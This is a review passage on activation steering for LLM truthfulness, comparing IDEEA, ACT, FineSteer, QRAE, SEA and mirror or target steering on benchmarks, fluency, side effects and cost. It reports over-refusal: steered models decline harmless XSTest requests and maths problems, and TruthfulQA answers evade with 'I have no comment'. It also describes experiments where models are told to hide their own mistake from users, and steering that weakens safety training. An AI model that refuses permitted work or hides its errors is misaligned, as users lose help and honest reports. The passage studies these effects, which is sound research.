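Min-perp beat Inference-Time Intervention on four of the six models and by 8.8 points on average. More than half of that lead comes from Llama 2 7B, where Inference-Time Intervention did worse than no steering. The search covered only steering strengths of 2, 4 and 6. A strength close to zero would have scored about the same as the unsteered model, so the low score is partly due to the search range. If Inference-Time Intervention had at least matched the unsteered model everywhere, min-perp's average lead would be 7.7 points. The nearest-cluster version beat Inference-Time Intervention on all six models, at least when the researchers tuned and scored every method on the same questions.

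On average, min-perp gave no fewer false answers than Inference-Time Intervention. Across the six models, the truth rate averaged 87.1% without steering and 90.4% with either method. Min-perp leads because its answers were more often informative, at 84.5% versus 75.9%. Using several vectors instead of one mostly replaced evasive answers with truthful, informative ones, which is valuable but did not further reduce hallucination. However, the researchers tuned both methods for the combined score, and tuning for truth alone might make their truth rates differ, though it would also reward refusals.

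Liao and colleagues found the same pattern when they tested ACT. ACT and Inference-Time Intervention had nearly the same True score (79.6% and 79.8%), but ACT had a higher Info score (91.2% against 86.4%). On LLaMA-7B, ACT's extra vectors instead raised the True score a great deal and lowered the Info score. The difference may come from how the models behaved before steering. LLaMA-7B gave informative answers 96% of the time but was usually wrong, so steering could remove many false answers. The newer chat models made far fewer false claims and evaded more questions.

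FineSteer might fit this pattern too. If GPT-4 marked evasive answers as incorrect, some of the improvement in FineSteer's True score could come from fewer evasions. The paper has no Info scores to check this against.

### Rivals without a set of vectors

SEA (spectral editing of activations) had the highest score on Llama 2 7B and Qwen2.5 7B in the IDEEA experiments, ahead of both versions of IDEEA. It has no clusters and no router. SEA keeps the directions in the residual stream that vary most closely with truthful examples and removes those that vary most closely with false ones. In essence, it multiplies every activation by the same matrix $A$:

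$$h' = A h, \qquad h' - h = (A - I)\,h$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves an activation unchanged. SEA applies the same matrix to every activation, but the resulting change depends on the activation. Its success is therefore evidence that clusters aren't necessary, but it doesn't show that every input needs the same change. SEA is also less reliable than IDEEA, since it gained only 0.8 points on Mistral 7B and slightly lowered the score on Gemma 2 2B.

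IDEEA's abstract claims an average gain of 9.9% over the best input-independent baseline, a comparison that seems to exclude SEA. With SEA included, the better version of IDEEA beats the best rival by about 5% on average, based on the scores Wang and colleagues report without cross-validation.

ACT compared less favorably with other methods in Liao and colleagues' experiments on Llama 3 8B Instruct. It scored 72.6% on True\*Info, 3.6 points above Inference-Time Intervention and almost level with SEA (72.3%). DoLa, which contrasts the predictions of early and late layers instead of using steering vectors, reached 71.8%. Truth Forest, with one merged vector per head, reached 73.2%. HPR, which rotates activations instead of adding a vector to them, scored highest of the earlier methods at 78.5%. It also raised MC1 by 11.0 points, compared with 3.1 for ACT. QRAE itself scored 85.1% on True\*Info.

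Liao and colleagues ran this comparison to evaluate their own method, and they don't describe how they tuned the competing methods. Still, they seem to have tested ACT fairly. They measured a gain of 10.6 points, close to the 10.5 points that Wang and colleagues had reported for LLaMA 3 8B, though with a different judge and much lower scores. The comparison therefore reproduces ACT's overall gain, but not its large lead over single-vector methods, which was reported as 10.7 points over the best of them on LLaMA-7B.

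### Transfer to other questions

A vector set learned on TruthfulQA would be much more useful if it also reduced mistakes on ordinary factual questions. Liao and colleagues tested whether QRAE's gains carry over to other datasets by training it on each of three datasets and testing it on all three. The table shows the MC1 gain in points for Llama 3 8B Instruct.

| Tested on | Trained on TruthfulQA | Trained on Natural Questions | Trained on TriviaQA |
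|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 24.2 | 6.2 | 7.6 |
| Natural Questions | 5.2 | 17.2 | 6.7 |
| TriviaQA | 3.7 | 8.8 | 14.5 |

On average, about a third of the gain carries over to another dataset. Natural Questions was the most useful training set for TriviaQA, which makes sense because both consist of ordinary factual questions. TruthfulQA looks like a poor choice of training data for reducing factual errors.

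ACT transferred less, with a gain of 1.9 points on both Natural Questions and MMLU. Wang and colleagues didn't test steering with only one vector on these datasets, so the result doesn't show whether several vectors transfer better than one.

All of these tests ask the model to rank or select answers. Results are worse when it has to write them. The TruthFlow experiments trained on all of TruthfulQA and then had Llama 3 8B write answers to questions from three other datasets. TruthFlow raised the True score by only 0.1 points on HaluEval, 0.2 on Natural Questions and 0.9 on TriviaQA, though Wang and colleagues describe the transfer as remarkable. Inference-Time Intervention lowered the score by 11.0, 8.6 and 5.5 points. *Steering When Necessary* had found that Inference-Time Intervention improved multiple-choice scores on Natural Questions and TriviaQA. The two papers used different models,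 but steering may well improve a model's ranking of answers while making its written answers worse.

The FineSteer and IDEEA papers test truthfulness only on TruthfulQA. FineSteer steers the residual stream, which is a reason for caution. When Simhi and colleagues did this on Natural Questions, they corrected fewer hallucinations and damaged correct answers, which cancelled the benefit. FineSteer steers one layer rather than their five, so it may not have the same problem.

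IDEEA does test transfer for toxicity, applying vectors from one set of safe and unsafe replies to a different set of malicious prompts. The nearest-cluster version raised the share of safe replies from 74.0% to 84.7%. Min-perp reached 78.9%, about the same as Inference-Time Intervention (79.1%). Clustering can therefore help on new data, but how much it helps depends on the rule that selects the vector.

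### Larger models and practical use

FineSteer's experiments cover models of 3 to 9 billion parameters, and IDEEA's cover 2 to 9 billion. Weng and colleagues list larger models as an open question. QRAE's experiments go up to Llama 2 13B Chat.

ACT was also tested on larger models, but only from the first LLaMA generation. Wang and colleagues found that with steering alone, models above 7 billion parameters increasingly replied that they had no comment, so they added example questions and answers to the prompt. With these examples, ACT raised the True score by 11 to 16 points at every size from 7 to 65 billion parameters. The gains in True\*Info were smaller and uneven, at 7.1 points for 7B, 2.6 for 13B, 6.8 for 33B and 1.6 for 65B.

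If we again assume that every false answer was informative, the share of answers that were both truthful and informative rose by about 6 points at 7B and 7 at 33B, but didn't rise at 13B or 65B. TruthFlow also improved a larger model less, raising the True score by 10.0 points on Llama 2 7B Chat and by 2.5 on the 13B version.

These results don't show that steering stops working as models grow. Calderon and colleagues found that frontier models store many facts they fail to recall, so larger models could have more errors for steering to correct. But ACT's tests on models above 7B parameters didn't include a single-vector version, so they can't show whether using several vectors is more or less useful in larger models.

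The experiments also differ from ordinary chatbot use, since they consist mostly of single questions with short answers. Wang and colleagues say ACT still needs testing on conversations with several turns. The ACT, FineSteer and IDEEA papers don't describe use in a released product.

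## What steering costs in informativeness, fluency and other abilities

A steering vector rarely changes truthfulness alone. It can also make answers vaguer or less fluent, stop a model from doing arithmetic, or shift the political opinions it expresses. The mixture papers measure the loss of informativeness fairly well, but most evidence on the other effects comes from methods that add a single vector or from vectors built for purposes other than truthfulness.

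### Informativeness

In the IDEEA experiments, Wang and colleagues counted how many of each model's TruthfulQA answers were uninformative, and how many of those were refusals such as "I have no comment". The table shows their results for Llama 2 7B as shares of all answers. The last column is the difference between the other two.

| Method | Uninformative | Refusals | Uninformative for other reasons |
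|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 37.0% | 36.5% | 0.5% |
| Inference-Time Intervention | 45.1% | 30.6% | 14.5% |
| Contrastive activation addition | 17.0% | 15.4% | 1.6% |
| SEA | 10.9% | 7.6% | 3.3% |
| IDEEA (nearest-cluster) | 19.8% | 14.4% | 5.4% |
| IDEEA (min-perp) | 15.2% | 8.1% | 7.1% |

IDEEA's min-perp rule, which changes the activation's direction as little as possible, cut uninformative answers by more than half. The share of truthful answers fell only slightly, from 93.7% without steering to 92.9% with min-perp.

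Wang and colleagues write that refusals rose under Inference-Time Intervention, but in their figures refusals fell from 36.5% to 30.6%. The refusals they counted therefore don't explain the increase in uninformative answers. On Llama 3 8B, 27.6% of answers were uninformative under Inference-Time Intervention and only 0.3% were refusals, whereas nearly all of the unsteered model's uninformative answers were refusals. The paper gives no examples of these answers. They may be vague or off the point, or they may be refusals worded in ways the researchers didn't count, and reading a hundred of them would settle which.

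These figures don't fit the explanation that a single truthfulness vector pushes chat models towards refusing. Contrastive activation addition also adds one fixed vector, and it cut uninformative answers to 17.0%, almost as far as min-perp did. Inference-Time Intervention's trouble on Llama 2 7B therefore seems to come from how or where it steers rather than from using one vector. Both methods' effects also depend on the model. Inference-Time Intervention lowered the share of uninformative answers from 26.8% to 9.1% on Gemma 2 9B, while min-perp raised it from 4.1% to 7.3% on Mistral 7B.

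ACT's effect on informativeness also varies by model. The table gives Info scores calculated from the True and True\*Info scores that Wang and colleagues report. LLaMA 3 has 8 billion parameters and the others have 7 billion.

| Model | Info, unsteered | Info with ACT |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 99% | 93% |
| LLaMA | 96% | 73% |
| Vicuna | 90% | 79% |
| LLaMA 2 | 90% | 89% |
| LLaMA 2 Chat | 79% | 89% |
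| LLaMA 3 | 72% | 75% |

The four models that started at 90% or more became less informative, while the two that started below 80% became more informative. For example, when asked whether any carpets can fly, LLaMA 2 Chat replied "I have no comment" without ACT, but answered that none can with ACT.

The test prompt probably exaggerates the loss of informativeness from steering. It includes an instruction to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain, so some evasive answers are the model following that instruction, and a steering vector could make it do so more often. These results don't show how much less informative steering would make a chatbot that wasn't given the instruction.

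The Info score understates the loss of informativeness because it doesn't measure lost detail. Asked how poverty has changed in Africa, unsteered LLaMA 2 Chat said that extreme poverty had fallen from 56% in 1990 to 33% in 2015. With ACT, it said that rates had varied but fallen significantly since the 1990s. A judge could reasonably rate both answers as informative. Steering made the answer less useful if the figures were right, but removed an error if they were wrong. Counting and checking the specific claims in each answer would show which happens more often.

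The simplest remedy is to tune for informativeness as well as truth, as Wang and colleagues did for IDEEA. Someone who can't accept a more evasive model could also discard any setting that lowers the Info score below the unsteered model's.

### Fluency

For ACT, Wang and colleagues measured cross-entropy, which is higher when a model finds text harder to predict. For a text of $T$ tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, it is

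$$H = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

and perplexity is $e^H$. ACT raised LLaMA-7B's cross-entropy on ordinary web text from 2.16 to 2.43, a 31% rise in perplexity. The difference-of-means version of Inference-Time Intervention raised it to 2.88, which about doubles perplexity, and Representation Engineering raised it to 3.35, which more than triples it. ACT did less well on LLaMA 3, where perplexity doubled.

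These figures measure how well a steered model predicts human-written text, not how well its own text reads. Wang and colleagues list the smoothness of the generated text as an open question, and the IDEEA and FineSteer papers don't measure it either. IDEEA can switch vectors from one token to the next, which could plausibly make sentences less smooth.

The fullest recent evidence on fluency comes from *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026), which used single vectors to steer Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3.6 27B towards honesty. In each of 112 test scenarios, the system prompt told the model that it had made a particular mistake, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and instructed it to hide this from the user. Steering was meant to make the model admit the mistake it had been told about, which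 is a different task from correcting a mistaken belief.

They compared three ways of adding the same direction. Let $\hat v$ be the unit-length honesty direction, and let $\rho = \langle h, \hat v\rangle$ be the component of a token's activation $h$ along it. A classifier trained on honest and dishonest replies gives a boundary $m$, and a token counts as dishonest if $\rho < m$.

- Fixed steering adds the same vector to every token.
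- Target steering moves each token below the boundary to a fixed position $s$ on the honest side, so $h' = h + (s - \rho)\,\hat v$.
- Mirror steering moves each token below the boundary in proportion to its distance from it, so $h' = h + 2\alpha(m - \rho)\,\hat v$. With $\alpha = 1$, the token lands at its mirror image across the boundary.

Another language model scored the replies from 0 to 100, separately for honesty and for coherence (fluency, grammar and structure). The table shows both scores for Llama 3.3 70B, along with its accuracy on the MMLU exam questions under the same steering.

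| Steering | Honesty | Coherence | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 94 | 82.2% |
| Fixed | 75 | 89 | about 69% |
| Target | 77 | 87 | 65.8% |
| Mirror | 62 | 89 | 78.9% |

Coherence fell by only 5 to 7 points, partly because Herbster and colleagues excluded settings with coherence below about 85, which is 90% of the model's score when its prompt asks for honesty. They then chose the most honest of the remaining settings. Fluent settings therefore exist, but a typical setting may not be fluent.

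Stronger steering can do much more damage. With a second vector, for compassion, fixed steering at high strength badly reduced coherence when applied beyond layer 30. It also lengthened replies from about 360 tokens to about 1,000. Target and mirror steering did not make replies longer than the unsteered model's.

Some damage appears only in longer conversations, so TruthfulQA, which asks single questions, would miss it. Under fixed compassion steering, the share of repeated four-token sequences within a reply rose from about 4% to 18% over ten turns, but it stayed level under mirror steering. Under honesty steering, this repetition stayed below 5% with all three methods, although fixed steering still reused more sentences from earlier turns than mirror steering did.

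When Herbster and colleagues steered only the tokens of the reply, not the prompt, coherence rose by only about 2 points and honesty dropped to between 38 and 42. Much of the benefit of steering the prompt may come from weakening the instruction to deceive. An ordinary factual question contains no such instruction, so steering only the reply might weaken a truthfulness vector's effect less.

The right strength also differs between models. On Llama 3, FineSteer's performance kept improving as the strength rose from 1.5 to 4.0. On Qwen2.5 7B, performance fell sharply above 3.0 and was close to zero at 1.5, far below the unsteered model's score on either of the paper's tasks. The fall above 3.0 is consistent with broken text. The result at 1.5 is harder to explain, because weaker steering should leave the model closer to its normal behaviour. It may be an error in the experiment.

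A judge that scores only truthfulness can also reward broken text, since nonsense makes no false claims. To avoid a similar problem in a toxicity test, Wang and colleagues gave the judge a third label, "invalid", for looping, incoherent or irrelevant replies, which it had to rule out before calling a reply safe. The same label would be easy to add to a truthfulness test.

### Arithmetic and general knowledge

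FineSteer's results show that ungated steering can badly hurt performance on unrelated tasks. Weng and colleagues tested steered models on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and on XSTest, which has 250 harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones, such as how to kill a Python process. The XSTest score is the share of these requests that the model answered.

| Method | Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | Qwen2.5 7B, XSTest | Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | Llama 3.1 8B, XSTest |
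|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 97% | 96.4% | 87% | 92.8% |
| TruthFlow | 0% | 7.2% | 74% | 66.4% |
| BiPO | 41% | 7.2% | 16% | 8.4% |
| AlphaSteer | 95% | 95.7% | 91% | 88.0% |
| FineSteer | 95% | 96.0% | 89% | 90.6% |

AlphaSteer and FineSteer both decide whether to steer each query, while TruthFlow and BiPO steer every query. Every GSM8K score is a whole percentage, which suggests about 100 problems per test. If so, differences of 2 to 4 points, including the apparent gains on Llama, could easily be due to chance.

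All these vectors were built to defend against jailbreaks, so they push the model towards refusing. That probably explains TruthFlow's score of zero on Qwen. The same model answered only 7.2% of harmless requests, so it was most likely refusing maths problems that it could still solve. A truthfulness vector pushes in a different direction and could harm arithmetic less, or in a different way. The FineSteer paper doesn't report GSM8K scores for its truthfulness vectors, although that test would be easy to run.

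FineSteer's gate, rather than its mixture of vectors, preserves the model's arithmetic ability. On GSM8K with Qwen, removing the gate reduced accuracy from 95% to 34%, while keeping the gate but using only one global vector gave 94%. Any single-vector method could therefore add such a gate and get nearly the same protection.

FineSteer's gate needs fewer training examples than AlphaSteer's. With 2,000 general queries for training, Qwen kept 94% accuracy on GSM8K under FineSteer but fell to 55% under AlphaSteer, which needed 12,000 queries to reach 95%. FineSteer's gate learns only two numbers in this version, whereas AlphaSteer learns a large matrix.

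Target steering with the honesty vector lowered Llama 3.3 70B's MMLU score by 16 points. Herbster and colleagues traced the loss to neutral tokens that fell below the honesty boundary and so were steered when they should not have been. The classifier was trained only on honest and dishonest replies, so it had not learned to place neutral text on the honest side.

Mirror steering misclassifies the same tokens but moves most of them less. Suppose the boundary is at 0, the target is at 10, and a neutral token lies at −0.05. Target steering moves the token by 10.05, while mirror steering with $\alpha = 4$, the strength used in the experiment, moves it by 0.4. The actual target lay 36 standard deviations above the average honest reply, which explains why a small error in classifying a token could do so much harm.

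Mirror steering lost only about 3 points on MMLU, but it raised honesty less, to 62 compared with 77 for target steering. The gap was smaller on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure, where mirror steering reached 75.5% and target steering 81.2%, compared with 53.6% without steering. The extra honesty from target steering probably isn't worth 13 points of MMLU accuracy for a general assistant, though it could be for other uses.

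The loss also depended on the vector and the model. With the compassion vector, target steering lowered Llama's MMLU score by about 4 points, while mirror steering barely lowered it. Target steering preserved Qwen3.6's abilities even with the honesty vector. To reduce the loss on Llama, it would make sense to train the classifier on neutral text as well, much as FineSteer trains its gate on general queries.

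ACT's small gain on MMLU is only weak evidence that it doesn't harm general knowledge, since LLaMA-7B started at 35.0%, just 10 points above guessing. Repeating the test on a stronger model would provide much better evidence.

### Side effects on other behaviour

Steering can change a model's behaviour in ways that neither truthfulness tests nor exams detect. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *STEERINGSAFETY*, applied five single-vector methods to Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They steered one behaviour at a time and measured what happened on 17 datasets, covering bias, harmful requests, flattery, moral judgement, political views and reasoning, among others. They summarised the side effects as

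$$E = \sqrt{\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d \in D} (y'_d - y_d)^2}$$

where $D$ is the collection of datasets that the steering didn't target, and $y_d$ and $y'_d$ are the scores on dataset $d$ before and after steering. Squaring makes a few large changes count for more than many small ones. It also means that an accidental improvement raises $E$ as much as an accidental harm, so the direction of each change has to come from the separate results.

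The hallucination tests covered answers that contradict a supplied text and answers that invent facts. Steering against contradictions caused large swings in social bias and political views in Gemma and Llama. Gemma agreed more often with left-leaning statements, while Llama agreed more often with right-leaning ones. So a developer can't assume that a side effect found in one model will appear in another, or that it will go in the same direction if it does.

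Reducing one kind of hallucination could increase the other. On Llama, a PCA-based method and contrastive activation addition both made the model invent fewer facts. The PCA-based method also reduced contradictions, but contrastive activation addition made them more common. Combining both kinds of hallucination into a single score could hide that increase.

The most serious side effect was damage to safety training. In one experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, steering against contradictions left the model partly willing to comply with harmful requests, more biased and worse at moral judgements. The method steered only inputs that met a condition, which was meant to limit side effects, but these problems still appeared. Herbster and colleagues cite two later studies that also link steering to weaker safety. These findings are a reason to rerun a model's safety tests with steering switched on when deploying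 a truthfulness vector.

Siu and colleagues compared benefits with side effects by dividing each method's improvement on hallucination by $E$. The ratio was positive for all five methods on Llama and Qwen, but negative for four of the five on Gemma. Since $E$ can't be negative, those four methods made hallucination worse on average while also changing other behaviour.

Reasoning was the most stable ability, with side effects below 2% in every case. The two studies chose their settings differently, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with the 16-point loss on MMLU. By default, Siu and colleagues rejected settings that greatly changed the model's predictions on ordinary instructions. Herbster and colleagues required only that the text stay coherent, and coherent text can still contain wrong answers.

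This filter is an easy way to reduce side effects. When Siu and colleagues removed it, side effects more than doubled in many cases. Steering only some inputs, without the filter, usually reduced hallucination at least as much as steering with the filter, but had slightly larger side effects. They didn't test selective steering and the filter together.

None of these experiments used a mixture. A mixture's side effects could vary from question to question, because different questions receive different vectors. If one of three stored vectors shifted political views by 9 points, the other two caused no shift, and the router used all three equally often, the average shift would be only 3 points. Testing each vector separately would reveal such problems, and a developer could then correct or remove the harmful vector.

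### Running and tuning costs

Steering adds very little to the time a model takes to answer. With ACT, LLaMA-7B took 18.53 minutes to run through TruthfulQA instead of 18.16, or about 2% longer. With three clusters of 24 heads, ACT evaluates at most 72 probes of 128 weights for each token. This takes roughly 9,000 multiplications, while the model itself needs several billion. Most of the extra time must therefore come from how the software inserts the steering, or from changes in the length of the answers.

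FineSteer takes 0.05 milliseconds more per token than a fixed vector, which adds 25 milliseconds to a 500-token answer that takes about 20 seconds. Weng and colleagues don't report a time for the unsteered model, but Herbster and colleagues report one alongside the times for their single-vector methods. Llama 3.3 70B took 60.88 milliseconds per token without steering and between 60.62 and 61.29 with it, a difference they attribute to measurement noise. They tested one request at a time. A busy service processes many requests together, so a mixture would have to apply different vectors to different requests in the same batch.

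Developers also can't write a mixture into the model's bias terms, as they can with a fixed vector, because a mixture's vector depends on the input.

Tuning a steering method takes far more computation than running it. For IDEEA, Wang and colleagues tried three numbers of heads, three strengths and five numbers of clusters, which makes 45 combinations for each model and selection rule. Each combination takes about 30 minutes, so the search takes 22.5 hours on one GPU, while collecting the activations takes five minutes. Inference-Time Intervention has no clusters to choose, so the same search needs nine combinations and 4.5 hours.

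Developers would have to repeat much of this work for every new model. Herbster and colleagues found that steering worked best about a third of the way through Llama 3.3's layers but halfway through Qwen3.6's, so they couldn't carry the choice of layer over from one model to the other. Checking every combination of settings for evasive answers, broken text, lost abilities and weakened safety would add more test runs, though a developer could avoid most of these by checking only the few combinations that do best on truthfulness.
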